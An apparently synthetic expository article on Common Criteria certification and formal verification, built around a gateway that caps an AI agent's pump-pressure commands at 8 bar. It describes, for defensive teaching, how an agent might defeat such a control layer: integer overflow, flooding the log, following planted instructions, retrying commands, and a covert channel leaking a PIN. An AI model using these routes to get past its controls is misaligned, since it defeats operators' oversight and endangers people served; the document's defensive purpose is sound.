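# Security certification and formal verification of software that controls high-risk AI

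## What security certification is and who carries it out

Security certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that an independent evaluation found a product to meet stated security requirements. The US government began evaluating commercial products this way in the 1980s, for computers that handled classified information. The practice has since spread to ordinary goods. *Common Criteria*, sec-certs' public database of certificates under the main international standard, holds 6,995 records, and recent ones cover passport chips and network switches.

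Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run a pumping station. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by issuing a series of commands to connected tools. Here the commands set the water pressure, and the pipes downstream may burst above 8 bar. The company therefore puts a gateway, a small computer that checks every command, between the agent and the pump controller. The agent may send "set the pressure to 6 bar" or "raise the pressure by half a bar". The gateway keeps a record of the current setting, calculates what the new one would be, forwards the command if the result is 8 bar or less, and otherwise drops it. It must never let the setting exceed 8 bar, whatever the agent sends.

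Neither the buyer of this box nor a regulator responsible for two hundred such stations built it, so both need evidence that they can trust it. The maker's assurances are some evidence, but the maker wants to sell. A buyer can try a few hundred commands on a sample unit and learn how it handles those commands. Reading the source code would reveal more, but the maker would have to hand it over, and few water companies employ anyone able to judge it. In certification, a competent outsider sees the code in confidence, examines the product once, and publishes a conclusion that every later buyer can rely on.

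### Who does what

The developer builds the gateway, applies for the certificate and pays for the work. An evaluation laboratory examines the gateway and its documents against the stated requirements. A certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certification body are competent, but does not examine the gateway itself. It uses the international standards ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for certification bodies.

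| Country | Certification body | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) | National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | DAkkS |
| France | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) | COFRAC |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Standards Council of Canada |

The developer also hires the laboratory, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, so the laboratory has an obvious reason to keep its customer happy. As a check on this, the certification body oversees the technical work and can refuse the certificate. For the EU's own scheme, the EUCC, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) rules out self-assessment by developers and requires testing and certification to be carried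 out by entities that operate independently of each other. Certification bodies that work at the higher of the scheme's two levels must also be assessed by their peers at least every five years.

A certification body and a laboratory can operate independently even if the same company owns both. Private companies can act as certification bodies under the EUCC. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the company's certification body has already approved two atsec laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, which are still completing their accreditation. atsec also notes that the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

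### From application to publication

Under the EUCC, the gateway's developer would start with a Security Target, a document that states what the product protects, against which threats, and under which assumptions. The developer might claim that no setting above 8 bar reaches the pump controller. The threat would be an agent that can send any message. The assumptions would be that no other cable leads to the controller and that only the company's engineers can open the cabinet. The exact product, version and configuration examined is called the target of evaluation.

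Developers of common products can take many of their security requirements from a Protection Profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. NIAP accepts only products that claim conformance to a profile, so a maker who wanted an American certificate for an AI gateway would first need a suitable profile.

Next the developer signs a list of commitments and hands over the evidence, including source code if the depth of the evaluation requires it. The laboratory studies the evidence, runs its own tests, looks for exploitable weaknesses and writes an evaluation technical report. The certification body then checks that the report matches the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. If neither objects, the certification body issues the certificate and a certification report. It sends both to the national authority and to ENISA, the EU's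 cybersecurity agency, which publishes them with the certificate's current status (in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired).

An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years, and other schemes set shorter terms. In the sec-certs database, a certificate dated 1 June 2026 for American switch software expires in June 2028, while one with the same date for a French passport-chip application expires in June 2031.

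The developer commits to selling under the certificate only products strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined. This causes a problem when someone finds a flaw, because the repaired version is no longer identical. Between May and October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security posted six notices telling users of certified Citrix and Cisco network products to move to a repaired version, and each time it added that the repaired version was not certified. The EU has been working on the same problem. ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme* page records a December 2025 amendment on "assurance continuity", the rules for carrying confidence in a certified product over to a changed version.

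Products roughly like the gateway go through this process. The *Current certifications* page of Combitech, a Swedish laboratory, lists an "Information Exchange Gateway" that Saab developed and Combitech evaluated. Its assurance level is EAL4, on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7 that grades how deeply a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* list includes many office printers and switches for sharing a keyboard and screen between computers, as well as three devices that let data flow in only one direction. No product on the Canadian list is meant to decide what an AI agent may do.

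### Testing, evaluation and proof

People use "tested", "evaluated", "verified" and "certified" loosely, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Testing means running the product on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. If the gateway's behaviour depended only on one 32-bit number, a tester who tried a million numbers a second would get through all 4.3 billion in about 72 minutes. But the gateway also keeps track of the current setting, so its response to one command can depend on the commands before it. Testing all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible pairs of 32-bit numbers at the same speed would take about 585,000 years, and real sequences of commands are far longer than two.

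Besides testing the product, evaluators read its design, search for weaknesses, and check how the developer controls changes and delivers the product to customers.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program meets its formal specification in every case that the model covers. A formal specification is a statement, in mathematical language, of what a system must or must not do. For the gateway: after any sequence of commands, the pressure setting *p* is at most 8. A model is a mathematical description of how the system behaves. Let *r* be the setting that a command would produce, so that *r* = *x* for "set to *x*" and *r* = *p* + *d* for "raise by *d*". The gateway's rule is then:

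- if *r* ≤ 8, the new setting is *r*;
- if *r* > 8, the setting stays at *p*.

The proof is by induction. The engineers start the system at a setting of 8 or less. Suppose that *p* ≤ 8 before a command arrives. If *r* ≤ 8, the new setting is *r*, which is at most 8. If *r* > 8, the setting remains *p*, which is also at most 8. So no command can move the system from an allowed setting to a forbidden one, and neither can any sequence of commands, regardless of its length, who sends it or why.

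Proofs about real programs can have many thousands of steps, far more than a person can check reliably. Engineers therefore use a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whether a person or a machine found it.

Even a checked proof depends on things outside it. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, including parts that nobody has proved correct. For the gateway, it includes the filtering program, the operating system under it and the processor. The claim also depends on the engineer having entered the limit correctly, as 8 rather than 80.

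Certification is the statement issued after a product is evaluated. Most certified products have no formal proof, since the Common Criteria require formal methods only near the top of their scale of assurance levels. A gateway could also have a correct proof but no certificate, and the buyer would then have to find someone able to explain what had been proved.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

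Much of this vocabulary goes back to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which most people know as the Orange Book. The US Department of Defense (1985) issued it in December 1985 as a revision of a text from August 1983. A task force had already started work in 1967 on how to protect classified files on computers that many people used at once.

The Orange Book has seven classes: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Class D was for products that were evaluated but did not qualify for a higher class. In the C classes, users decided who else could see their files, and from C2 upwards the system logged what each user did. The B classes added labels for levels of secrecy, which the system enforced regardless of what users wanted, and B3 required a protective core small enough to analyse thoroughly.

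Class A1, "verified design", required the same security features as B3 but more mathematics. Developers had to supply a formal model of the security policy and a proof, like the one above, that the model starts in a secure state and that no step takes it to an insecure one. They also had to write a formal specification of the design and show, by a mixture of formal and informal argument, that it agreed with the model. The Department let developers match the source code to the specification by hand and left proofs about the code itself to the future.

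A government centre did the evaluations itself and put the results on an Evaluated Products List. The Orange Book can mislead a modern reader because it uses "certification" to mean the technical assessment of a particular system in support of a decision to use it, and "accreditation" to mean official permission to run it.

The scheme tied the depth of examination to a fixed set of features, nearly all of them about keeping secrets. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that its seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers, although many of its authors thought the principles would apply more widely. The pumping-station gateway would have fitted badly, because an A1 rating required secrecy labels and the gateway enforces a pressure limit and holds no secrets. The Department did allow evaluators to interpret the feature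 requirements for special cases, such as process control computers.

In 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom introduced the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which treated a product's security features separately from the depth of its evaluation. Developers now stated their own security claims in a Security Target, and evaluators used a scale from E0 to E6 to grade how thoroughly they had confirmed those claims. The four countries then joined the United States and Canada to write the Common Criteria, which kept this arrangement and replaced the earlier standards.

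The Common Criteria are also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. The current edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026. The standard has five parts: the general model, a catalogue of security functions, a catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for evaluation methods, and ready-made packages, which include the seven assurance levels. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, gives the method evaluators follow.

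Letting developers choose their own claims is risky. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the introduction that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". The gateway's maker could in principle get a certificate for the password screen and leave the 8 bar out of the Security Target, and a buyer who read only the certificate would not notice.

Thirty-six countries recognise certificates issued under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The Common Criteria Portal lists 18 members that authorise certificates, including the United States, Germany and France, and 18 that only accept them, including the United Kingdom. According to the Portal's *Certified Products* page, other members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, unless the product conforms to a Protection Profile that the members developed together. The arrangement therefore gives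 no extra recognition to the deepest evaluations, which are the ones that include proofs. Under the EUCC, by contrast, a certificate issued in one EU member state is valid in all the others.

Cryptography is certified partly separately, because the Common Criteria do not cover the inherent quality of encryption algorithms. The United States and Canada jointly run a programme that checks cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data, against the US standard FIPS 140. If the gateway accepted a new pressure limit only with an engineer's digital signature, its maker might well need two certificates, one for the module that checks signatures and one for the gateway.

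### The control layer and the AI model

Security deals with attacks, such as a criminal trying to burst the pipes, while safety deals with accidents, such as a worn sensor reporting the wrong pressure. The methods differ because attackers look for gaps and adapt. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks, but attacks have no such failure rate, so security evaluators estimate how much skill, time and equipment an attack would take. According to ISO/IEC, the Common Criteria can cover both security and safety, since they apply to risks from human activities, "malicious or otherwise", and from non-human ones.

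An AI agent's unsafe commands can be accidents, attacks or something in between. The agent may confuse bar with another unit, which is an accident. It may obey instructions that a stranger planted in a document, which is an attack. Or it may try one command after another until one is accepted, because that is how it approaches tasks. It is prudent to specify the gateway as if the agent were an attacker, because a gateway that stops every deliberate attempt to exceed 8 bar will also stop accidental ones sent over the same connection.

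The gateway is an example of a control layer, which is conventional software that sits between an AI model and the world and decides which of the model's requested actions take effect. The idea predates the AI. The Department of Defense defined a "front-end security filter" that applies a security policy to data entering or leaving a system, and it built its higher classes around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse. The Department reasoned that where this mechanism is strong, most of the other components can be "completely untrusted", as the model is in the pumping station.

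Programmers write the gateway in a language with defined rules, and what it must do can be stated in one line of arithmetic. The model consists of numbers produced by training, often many billions of them, and nobody knows how to specify mathematically what it should do in every situation, so there is nothing to prove it correct against. The water company may replace the model every few months, but the gateway and its certificate can stay as they are because the claim about 8 bar doesn't depend on the model.

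This makes control layers attractive for high-risk AI, meaning here AI whose failure could do serious harm (EU law defines the term by use). But the certificate covers only what is in the specification. An agent that always respects the upper pressure limit can still turn the pressure down to zero and leave a town without water, and the certificate would remain accurate. To prevent that, someone has to anticipate it and add a lower limit to the specification.

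## What evaluators must be shown at each assurance level

A laboratory examines a product against its Security Target and nothing else. A short Security Target for the pumping-station gateway could contain the following:

- Assets: the pipes downstream and, inside the box, the stored limit of 8 bar, the record of the current setting and the log of dropped commands.
- Threats: the agent finds a message, or a sequence of messages, that takes the setting above 8 bar; the agent changes the stored limit; the agent crashes or floods the gateway so that commands pass unchecked.
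- Assumptions: no other cable leads to the pump controller; only the company's engineers can open the cabinet; nobody changes the pressure at the controller itself, which would make the gateway's record wrong.
- Functional requirements: the gateway forwards a command only if the new setting would be within the limit; it accepts a new limit only from a keypad inside the cabinet; after a fault or restart it forwards nothing until an engineer confirms the current setting; it logs every command that it drops.
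- Assurance requirements: one of the seven levels, for example EAL4.

Developers normally take their functional requirements from the standard's catalogue, which fills a 297-page volume of the Common Criteria (2022). Some entries are templates with blanks. *Mind the Gap*, a 2010 discussion paper by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, quotes the template for a full log, in which the developer chooses whether the product must ignore new events, prevent them or overwrite the oldest records. If the gateway overwrites old records, an agent can erase the record of one revealing attempt by making thousands of later ones. If it prevents new events, it has to stop taking commands once the log is full, and an agent that fills the log leaves the pump stuck at its last setting until an engineer arrives.

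The laboratory checks that a requirement or an assumption covers each threat, but it doesn't verify the assumptions. It won't, for example, visit the pumping station to look for a second cable. A developer can therefore make an evaluation easier by assuming more. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of recurring evaluation failures, gives the example of a Security Target that leaves logins to the customer's central directory. The login then becomes an assumption, which the laboratory doesn't test. Each such transfer may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

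### The same gateway at EAL2, EAL4 and EAL7

The seven levels are predefined sets of requirements for design documents, user guidance, the product's life cycle, testing and vulnerability analysis. The gateway's functional requirements can stay the same from EAL2 to EAL7, while the required evidence for them increases. A developer can also add individual requirements from higher levels, which is what the plus sign in "EAL4+" means.

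EAL2 should demand no more effort than good commercial practice, according to the volume of the Common Criteria (2022) that defines the levels. The maker would describe each interface of the gateway (the port facing the agent, the port facing the pump controller, the keypad), including the error messages for refused commands. It would also outline the main parts of the design, such as the message reader, the limit check and the log. The laboratory would not see the source code. It would check that the maker keeps track of versions and ships the gateway securely, repeat a sample of the maker's tests, run some of its own, and then try to break in.

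At EAL4 the maker describes the design module by module, in enough detail that a programmer could write each module without making further design decisions. It must also make the source code of all the security functions available, though it may insist that the evaluators read it on its own premises. The evaluators need not read all of it, which the Common Criteria (2012), an earlier edition, describe as "likely impractical in almost all cases", so they check samples against the design. For a gateway of a few thousand lines, they could reasonably read everything. The life-cycle requirements now also cover the security of the maker's offices, its handling of bug reports and its programming tools. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a developer is likely to be able to afford for an existing product.

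For an EAL7 certificate, the maker must keep the code as simple as possible, show how all of it corresponds to the design, and supply formal models and proofs. The maker's tests must reach down to the source code, and the laboratory repeats all of them rather than a sample. In practice, the Common Criteria limit EAL7 to products with "tightly focused security functionality". A box that enforces one inequality fits that description better than almost any commercial product.

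The assumed attacker also becomes more capable at higher levels. At EAL1 the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests them. At EAL2 and EAL3 it assumes an attacker with "basic" attack potential, at EAL4 "enhanced-basic", at EAL5 "moderate", and at EAL6 and EAL7 "high". Patel describes the basic attacker as someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. That is a poor description of an AI agent that may spend years connected to the gateway. A water company could do without the formal models and still require an evaluation against the strongest attacker, by having the maker add the vulnerability analysis from EAL6 to an EAL4 evaluation.

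### Which documents must be formal

Semi-formal descriptions lie between ordinary prose and a formal specification. Beckert and colleagues expect most of them to be class diagrams, the kind programmers draw. EAL5 does not require formal methods, despite its reputation for doing so.

| Level | Security policy model | Functional specification | Design | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL5 | None | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Sample matched to the design |
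| EAL6 | Formal, with proof | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | All of it matched to the design |
| EAL7 | Formal, with proof | Semi-formal and formal | Semi-formal for modules, formal for subsystems, with proof | All of it matched to the design |

The security policy model defines what "secure" means for the product and comes with a proof that the product cannot reach an insecure state. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2022) divides such a model into features, which represent the security functions as the developer will implement them, and properties, the rules that must hold. The gateway's feature is the rule for updating the setting, and its property is *p* ≤ 8. The proof by induction in the previous section shows that the property holds under this rule. A pressure limit can be a security property because the Common Criteria have no fixed definition of security, and the model formalises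 whatever requirements the developer has claimed.

The functional specification describes what happens at each interface. At EAL6 it is semi-formal, so the developer argues that it agrees with the model. At EAL7 the developer also writes a formal version and must prove that it agrees with the model.

EAL7 also requires a formal description of the subsystems, which for the gateway might be the message reader, the limit check and the sender. The developer must prove that this design refines the functional specification, meaning that the subsystems together do only what the specification allows. The modules inside each subsystem still need only a semi-formal description.

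Under the 2012 edition, developers chose how much to model, so the gateway's maker could formally model only the pressure rule and leave out the keypad and the log. The 2022 edition requires a formal model of all the security functions (atsec, 2024). This rule has been hard to apply because complete models of complex products take so much work to build, prove and evaluate. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note that came with the December 2025 amendment to the EUCC, therefore still lets developers model only the parts that are meaningful for assurance. A complete model is realistic for the gateway, which has only four functional requirements.

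### The gap between the design and the code

At EAL7, officially named "formally verified design and tested", the developer formally verifies the design and tests the product. Beckert and colleagues found that no level of the Common Criteria requires a proof about the source code. The proofs start at the policy model and end at the formal design. The developer then maps the code to the design, and the evaluators judge whether the mapping is convincing. The developer does not have to derive the tests from the formal models.

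For example, the gateway could fail because of this gap. Suppose the programmer stores pressures in tenths of a bar, in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. The setting is 6 bar, stored as 60, and the agent sends "raise the pressure by 20 bar", stored as 200. The sum is 260, which does not fit into one byte, so the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 4. The gateway forwards the command because 0.4 bar is below the limit of 8 bar, and the controller raises the pressure to 26 bar. The proof about the model is still correct, because numbers in the model have no upper bound.

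An EAL7 laboratory would probably find this bug, because it can read the code, the code is simple, it tests at the level of that code, and overflow is a classic mistake. Subtler mistakes of the same kind are harder to find, and an EAL7 certificate does not mean that anyone has ruled them out.

Beckert and colleagues also asked whether code proofs could fit into the existing scheme. Their example was the Mondex electronic purse, a smart card that had earned the top ITSEC grade without any proof about its code. Other researchers had since rewritten its protocol in a version of Java for smart cards and proved the new code correct against specifications written as comments in the source files. Beckert and colleagues argued that such comments could serve as the code-level, design and functional documents that an evaluation needs, and that proof could even replace functional testing. They found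 the standard vague about how developers should use formal methods, so it was uncertain whether an evaluator would accept this. They did not want a level above EAL7 because they feared it would make industry even less willing to use formal verification.

Sixteen years later, the gap remains. In the 2026 ISO/IEC edition, the most demanding requirement for source code is still called "complete mapping". One commenter on a draft standard from ETSI, a European standards body, proposed that developers formally prove all security-relevant parts of a product correct, with a proof connecting the source code to the specification.

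The Common Criteria let a developer add "extended" assurance requirements to a level without waiting for a new edition. The gateway's Security Target could claim EAL4 plus a machine-checked proof of the code, if the developer justified the addition and the certification body accepted it.

### The retreat from the higher levels

A developer who does this work gets little credit for it abroad, because most countries outside the EU treat a foreign certificate above EAL2 as EAL2 unless the product follows a jointly developed Protection Profile.

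The United States has gone further and given up assurance levels. Its scheme uses "exact conformance", under which, in Patel's description, a laboratory evaluates every product in a category against the same profile, "no more and no less". The vulnerability analysis in these evaluations assumes only a basic attacker. Buyers can compare two firewalls directly under this scheme, whereas two EAL4 certificates may cover quite different claims. But a laboratory cannot go deeper for one product, even if the maker asks, because the Common Criteria forbid additions to a level when a Security Target claims exact conformance. The gateway's maker could not get a proof of its code counted in an American evaluation unless the relevant profile provided for one.

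The EU still grades the depth of evaluation, but more coarsely, because the EUCC has only two levels, "substantial" and "high". The Cybersecurity Act associates "substantial" with attackers of limited skills and resources, and "high" with state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The European Commission's regulation on the scheme bases the level on the vulnerability analysis. The analyses used at EAL1 to EAL3 lead to a "substantial" certificate, and those used from EAL4 upwards lead to a "high" one. An EAL4 product with no formal model and an EAL7 product with three layers of formal models are therefore both "high", and a buyer who wants to know the difference has to read the certification report.

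### How many products reach each level, and at what cost

Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* gave the following picture in 2025, with each "plus" certificate counted under its basic level.

| Level | Products with a current certificate |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | 21 |
| EAL2 | 253 |
| EAL3 | 97 |
| EAL4 | 383 |
| EAL5 | 346 |
| EAL6 | 168 |
| EAL7 | 5 |
| No EAL | 521 |
| Total | 1,794 |

Smart cards, chips and related devices made up 708 of these products, or 39%. The next largest groups were "other" devices and systems (294), office machines that print, scan and copy (257), and network equipment (237). Only 39 products, about 2%, were operating systems. Another 39 were "boundary protection" products such as firewalls, the group where the gateway would probably belong. All 186 American products were in the row without a level.

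Evaluations that include formal models are much more common than in 2010, when Beckert and colleagues counted three hardware devices and no software at EAL6 or above among more than a thousand certified products. By 2025 there were 173 products at these levels, almost a tenth of the total. Three countries had certified all of them: France (72), Germany (57) and the Netherlands (44). Hardly any reached EAL7, the only level that requires proofs about the design.

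Reliable figures for cost are scarce. Patel writes that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the 1990s, some vendors reported spending $1 million to $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. The cost per unit depends on sales. A $300,000 evaluation adds $1,500 to the price of each gateway if the maker sells two hundred, but a water company that commissions a single custom box pays the whole sum.

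EAL7 requires more than formal work. The developers of one smart-card product, a virtual machine for running small Java programs, did all the formal work that EAL7 calls for but had the product certified at EAL4+. According to Beckert and colleagues, a full EAL7 evaluation would have meant much more work on other tasks, such as integration and penetration testing.

### Where evaluations go wrong

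Patel's study draws on experience performing evaluations at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and on public records such as Security Targets and their revision histories. It sorts evaluation failures into nine classes. The study is better evidence of how evaluations fail than of how often they do, because it has no data on how common each class is and its first-hand evidence comes from one person at one laboratory.

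Many problems start before the laboratory sees the product. If a developer draws the boundary of the target of evaluation too widely, they have to produce design documents for third-party software libraries. If the boundary is too narrow, the certificate leaves out features that customers rely on. Some developers choose a Protection Profile to enter a market, then discover that it requires something their product lacks, such as local log storage. Others copy claims from an older product into the Security Target, so an evaluator might find only nine of the twelve encryption options listed.

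Laboratories test least thoroughly where testing is hardest. A laboratory can easily test how a device answers incoming connections, because the evaluator controls the other end. Making the device open its own connections with chosen settings is much harder, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the product to do it. Both kinds of test count equally towards the certificate.

Refusals are especially hard to verify. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed, so the evaluator cannot demonstrate that the wrong password was the reason. The gateway's sole purpose is to refuse commands, so its maker should have it log the reason for every refusal in a form that evaluators can collect.

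Evaluators must set up the product by following the maker's own instructions, and Patel reports that these sometimes leave it in a state that only a factory reset can fix. Customers face a bigger problem, because the certified configuration is often described in a separate supplement that few administrators know exists.

Patel traces seven of the nine classes to decisions the developer controls, and many of the remedies are cheap. For instance, the test procedures for a profile are public, so a developer can run them before paying a laboratory to do so.

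The other two come from the way certification works. The first is that the laboratory does its vulnerability analysis with a limited budget and a deadline, though the search for unknown flaws has no natural end. Researchers have found serious flaws even in chips that had passed the analysis for "high" attackers. The second is that products and their settings change after the certificate is issued.

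### When the product changes

A patched version is no longer the certified one, so for every security patch the water company must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now know about. Patel says all operators of certified products face this choice.

Under the EUCC regulation as the Commission issued it in 2024, a holder who wants the certificate to cover the patched version sends the certification body an analysis of what the change affects. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it can issue a new certificate based on that analysis. After a major change, the laboratory must evaluate the product again but can reuse earlier results that still apply. A developer can also have its patching procedure evaluated in advance and then use it for urgent repairs. Patel objects that such arrangements are too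 slow, because attackers can exploit a published flaw long before the paperwork is finished.

Settings also change. An engineer might enable an old protocol to connect an old sensor, or switch off a check while looking for a fault and forget to switch it back on. The product is then outside its certified configuration, and the owner gets no alert. Patel prefers to address this with a command that makes the device report whether it is still in the configuration the laboratory evaluated. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years.

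These procedures depend on having a stable version to return to. A developer who releases new software every week will replace the evaluated version many times before a months-long evaluation ends. With a cloud service, the customer has no copy to configure, and the provider changes the only one. Patel discusses two approaches. One is to certify the process that produces the software and spot-check some versions. The other is to certify a small, stable core and let everything around it change. Neither is yet developed enough for a certification body to use. A gateway around an AI agent is close to a small, stable core, provided that the maker avoids adding features to it.

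AI components are also difficult to evaluate against a Protection Profile, which lists what a product must do so that the laboratory can check each item. A trained model's behaviour does not come as a list, its version changes whenever its developer retrains it, and people discover its typical failures by experience. Patel does not know what a functional requirement for a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) should specify, or how a laboratory would test it.

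The gateway avoids this problem only as long as it contains no such model. Its maker can safely add a classifier to flag suspicious-looking commands if the classifier can block commands but never release them. Every command that reaches the pump controller will still have passed the 8-bar check, however badly the classifier performs, so the maker can leave the classifier out of the security claim.

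## What a proof of security establishes and what it leaves out

Half a century ago, computer scientists worked out how to contain untrusted software behind a small, trusted check for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that expected some users to be hostile and to write programs to get at other people's files. The panel recommended the reference monitor, which later became the basis of the Orange Book's higher classes. The monitor compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely.

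The panel measured GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so access was not always checked. Even if the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and a number of attempts to break in had already succeeded. Anderson did not expect further attempts to settle the question, because if a team of attackers fails to find a flaw, "the security state of the system is unknown".

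The size requirement makes proof feasible. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates "small enough" with "capable of being proved to be correct". Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on both proof and testing, cites an empirical study of large proof projects which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

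### An invariant of the gateway

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a system can reach. We can prove one for a version of the gateway with a single command. The gateway's state is the setting *p*, a whole number of bar, which starts at 8 or less. The agent can send raise(*d*), where *d* is a whole number, zero or more. If *p* + *d* ≤ 8, the gateway forwards the command and *p* + *d* becomes the new setting. Otherwise it drops the command and *p* stays the same.

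The same induction as in the first section shows that *p* ≤ 8 is an invariant. It holds at the start, and every command preserves it, because an accepted command changes the setting to *p* + *d*, which is at most 8, and a refused command leaves *p* unchanged. The engineer therefore only has to check a single command from an arbitrary allowed state, rather than sequences of commands.

So far, the proof covers only the gateway's own record, *p*. The pressure in the pipes depends on *q*, the setting in the pump controller, which the gateway never reads. The same method fails to prove that *q* ≤ 8. If *p* were 3 and *q* were 7, the gateway would accept raise(5), because 3 + 5 = 8, and the pump would go to 12. That state never arises in practice, but the proof has to show why. The solution is to prove the stronger claim that *p* = *q* and *p* ≤ 8. Each accepted command adds the same *d* to both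 numbers, so they stay equal, provided that they start equal and that nobody changes the pressure at the controller itself. The Security Target listed the second condition as an assumption, and this step of the proof relies on it.

Some formal methods check an invariant only between operations. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives the example of an airlock whose two doors must never be open together, specified in B, a formal method that industry uses for safety and security systems. A malicious developer can write an operation that opens door 1, opens door 2, waits, and locks door 2 again before it finishes. The proof still succeeds because only door 1 is open when the operation ends. A gateway could likewise send the pump to 26 bar and back to 6 while handling one command, unless the specification covers every message the gateway sends.

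### From the design to the code

The induction is about a rule on paper. To carry its conclusion over to a program, engineers prove refinement, and a standard way to do so is forward simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, define it for any two systems that move from state to state, here the program and the design. The engineer chooses a relation between the program's states and the design's states and then proves two things:

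- Every starting state of the program is related to some starting state of the design.
- Whenever the program can take a step, the design can get from any related state to a state related to the program's new one, with the same visible actions.

If both hold, the design can produce every sequence of visible actions that the program can. The proof is again by induction and builds a matching run of the design one step at a time. The gateway's visible actions are "forward *d*" and "drop *d*". In the design, the starting setting plus all the forwarded amounts never exceeds 8, so a simulation would establish the same for the program.

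Suppose the program has the overflow bug from the previous section, with its one-byte record *c* now in whole bar. The natural relation between the program and the design is *c* = *p*. When *c* = 7, the agent sends raise(250). The sum, 257, wraps to 1, so the program stores 1 and sends the pump a command to add 250. In the design, *p* = 7 and 7 + 250 is more than 8, so the only possible step is "drop 250". The program's step has no match in the design, and the proof fails there. An engineer attempting the simulation would therefore find the bug even without thinking of overflow, as an evaluator reading the code would have to.

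The faulty program satisfies the invariant *c* ≤ 8 for its own record, because the stored number goes from 7 to 1 and never exceeds 8. An engineer who tried to prove only this invariant would succeed, but the pipes would still burst.

One repair is to test whether *d* ≤ 8 − *c*. The engineer must first prove the invariant *c* ≤ 8, which ensures that the subtraction gives a number from 0 to 8 and cannot wrap. The test then succeeds exactly when *c* + *d* ≤ 8, so every step of the program has its match. Lynch and Vaandrager observe that real simulation proofs almost always start with such invariants. They also show that some correct implementations have no forward simulation. For those, engineers can combine forward simulation with a backward version that matches steps from their end states.

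### Why secrecy is harder

Suppose the gateway also stores a PIN that engineers type in to change the limit, and the agent must not learn it. No single run can show whether the PIN leaks, because the reply "refused" is a leak only if a different PIN would have produced a different reply.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains in plain language that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second receives afterwards. For the gateway, this means that in any two runs where the agent sends the same commands and only the PIN differs, the agent must receive the same replies. The usual logics for specifying programs cannot express this requirement because their formulas describe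 one run at a time, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains. Requirements that compare runs are called hyperproperties.

Engineers can often still use an ordinary invariant by reasoning about two copies of the system side by side, a technique called self-composition. CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties (Apr-Jun '14)* (2014), a research project's progress report, recommends this when a fixed number of runs is enough to show a violation. In the gateway example, the two copies have different PINs but start with the same setting *p* and receive the same commands. Each decision depends only on *p* and *d*, so both copies send the same reply and move to the same new setting. By induction, their replies never differ. The drawback is that the combined system has twice as many variables.

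Secrecy can also be lost when a design is turned into code. Suppose the specification lets the programmer choose whether the gateway answers a forbidden command with "refused" or "over limit". Both answers are possible with every PIN, so an agent that knows only the specification learns nothing from them. But a malicious programmer could make the gateway answer "refused" when the next binary digit of the PIN is 0 and "over limit" when it is 1. Fourteen forbidden commands are then enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. The specification allows all these replies, so a forward simulation exists and the proof about pressure is unaffected. Jaeger and Hardin construct the same kind of leak from an operation that may return either true or false, and theirs reveals a private key one bit at a time.

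This is because refinement removes possible behaviours. If *p* ≤ 8 in every run of the design, it remains true when refinement removes some of those runs. But this loose kind of secrecy requires every run to have a partner that has a different PIN but looks the same to the agent, and refinement can remove that partner. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* states the general result that refinement can make a secure system insecure.

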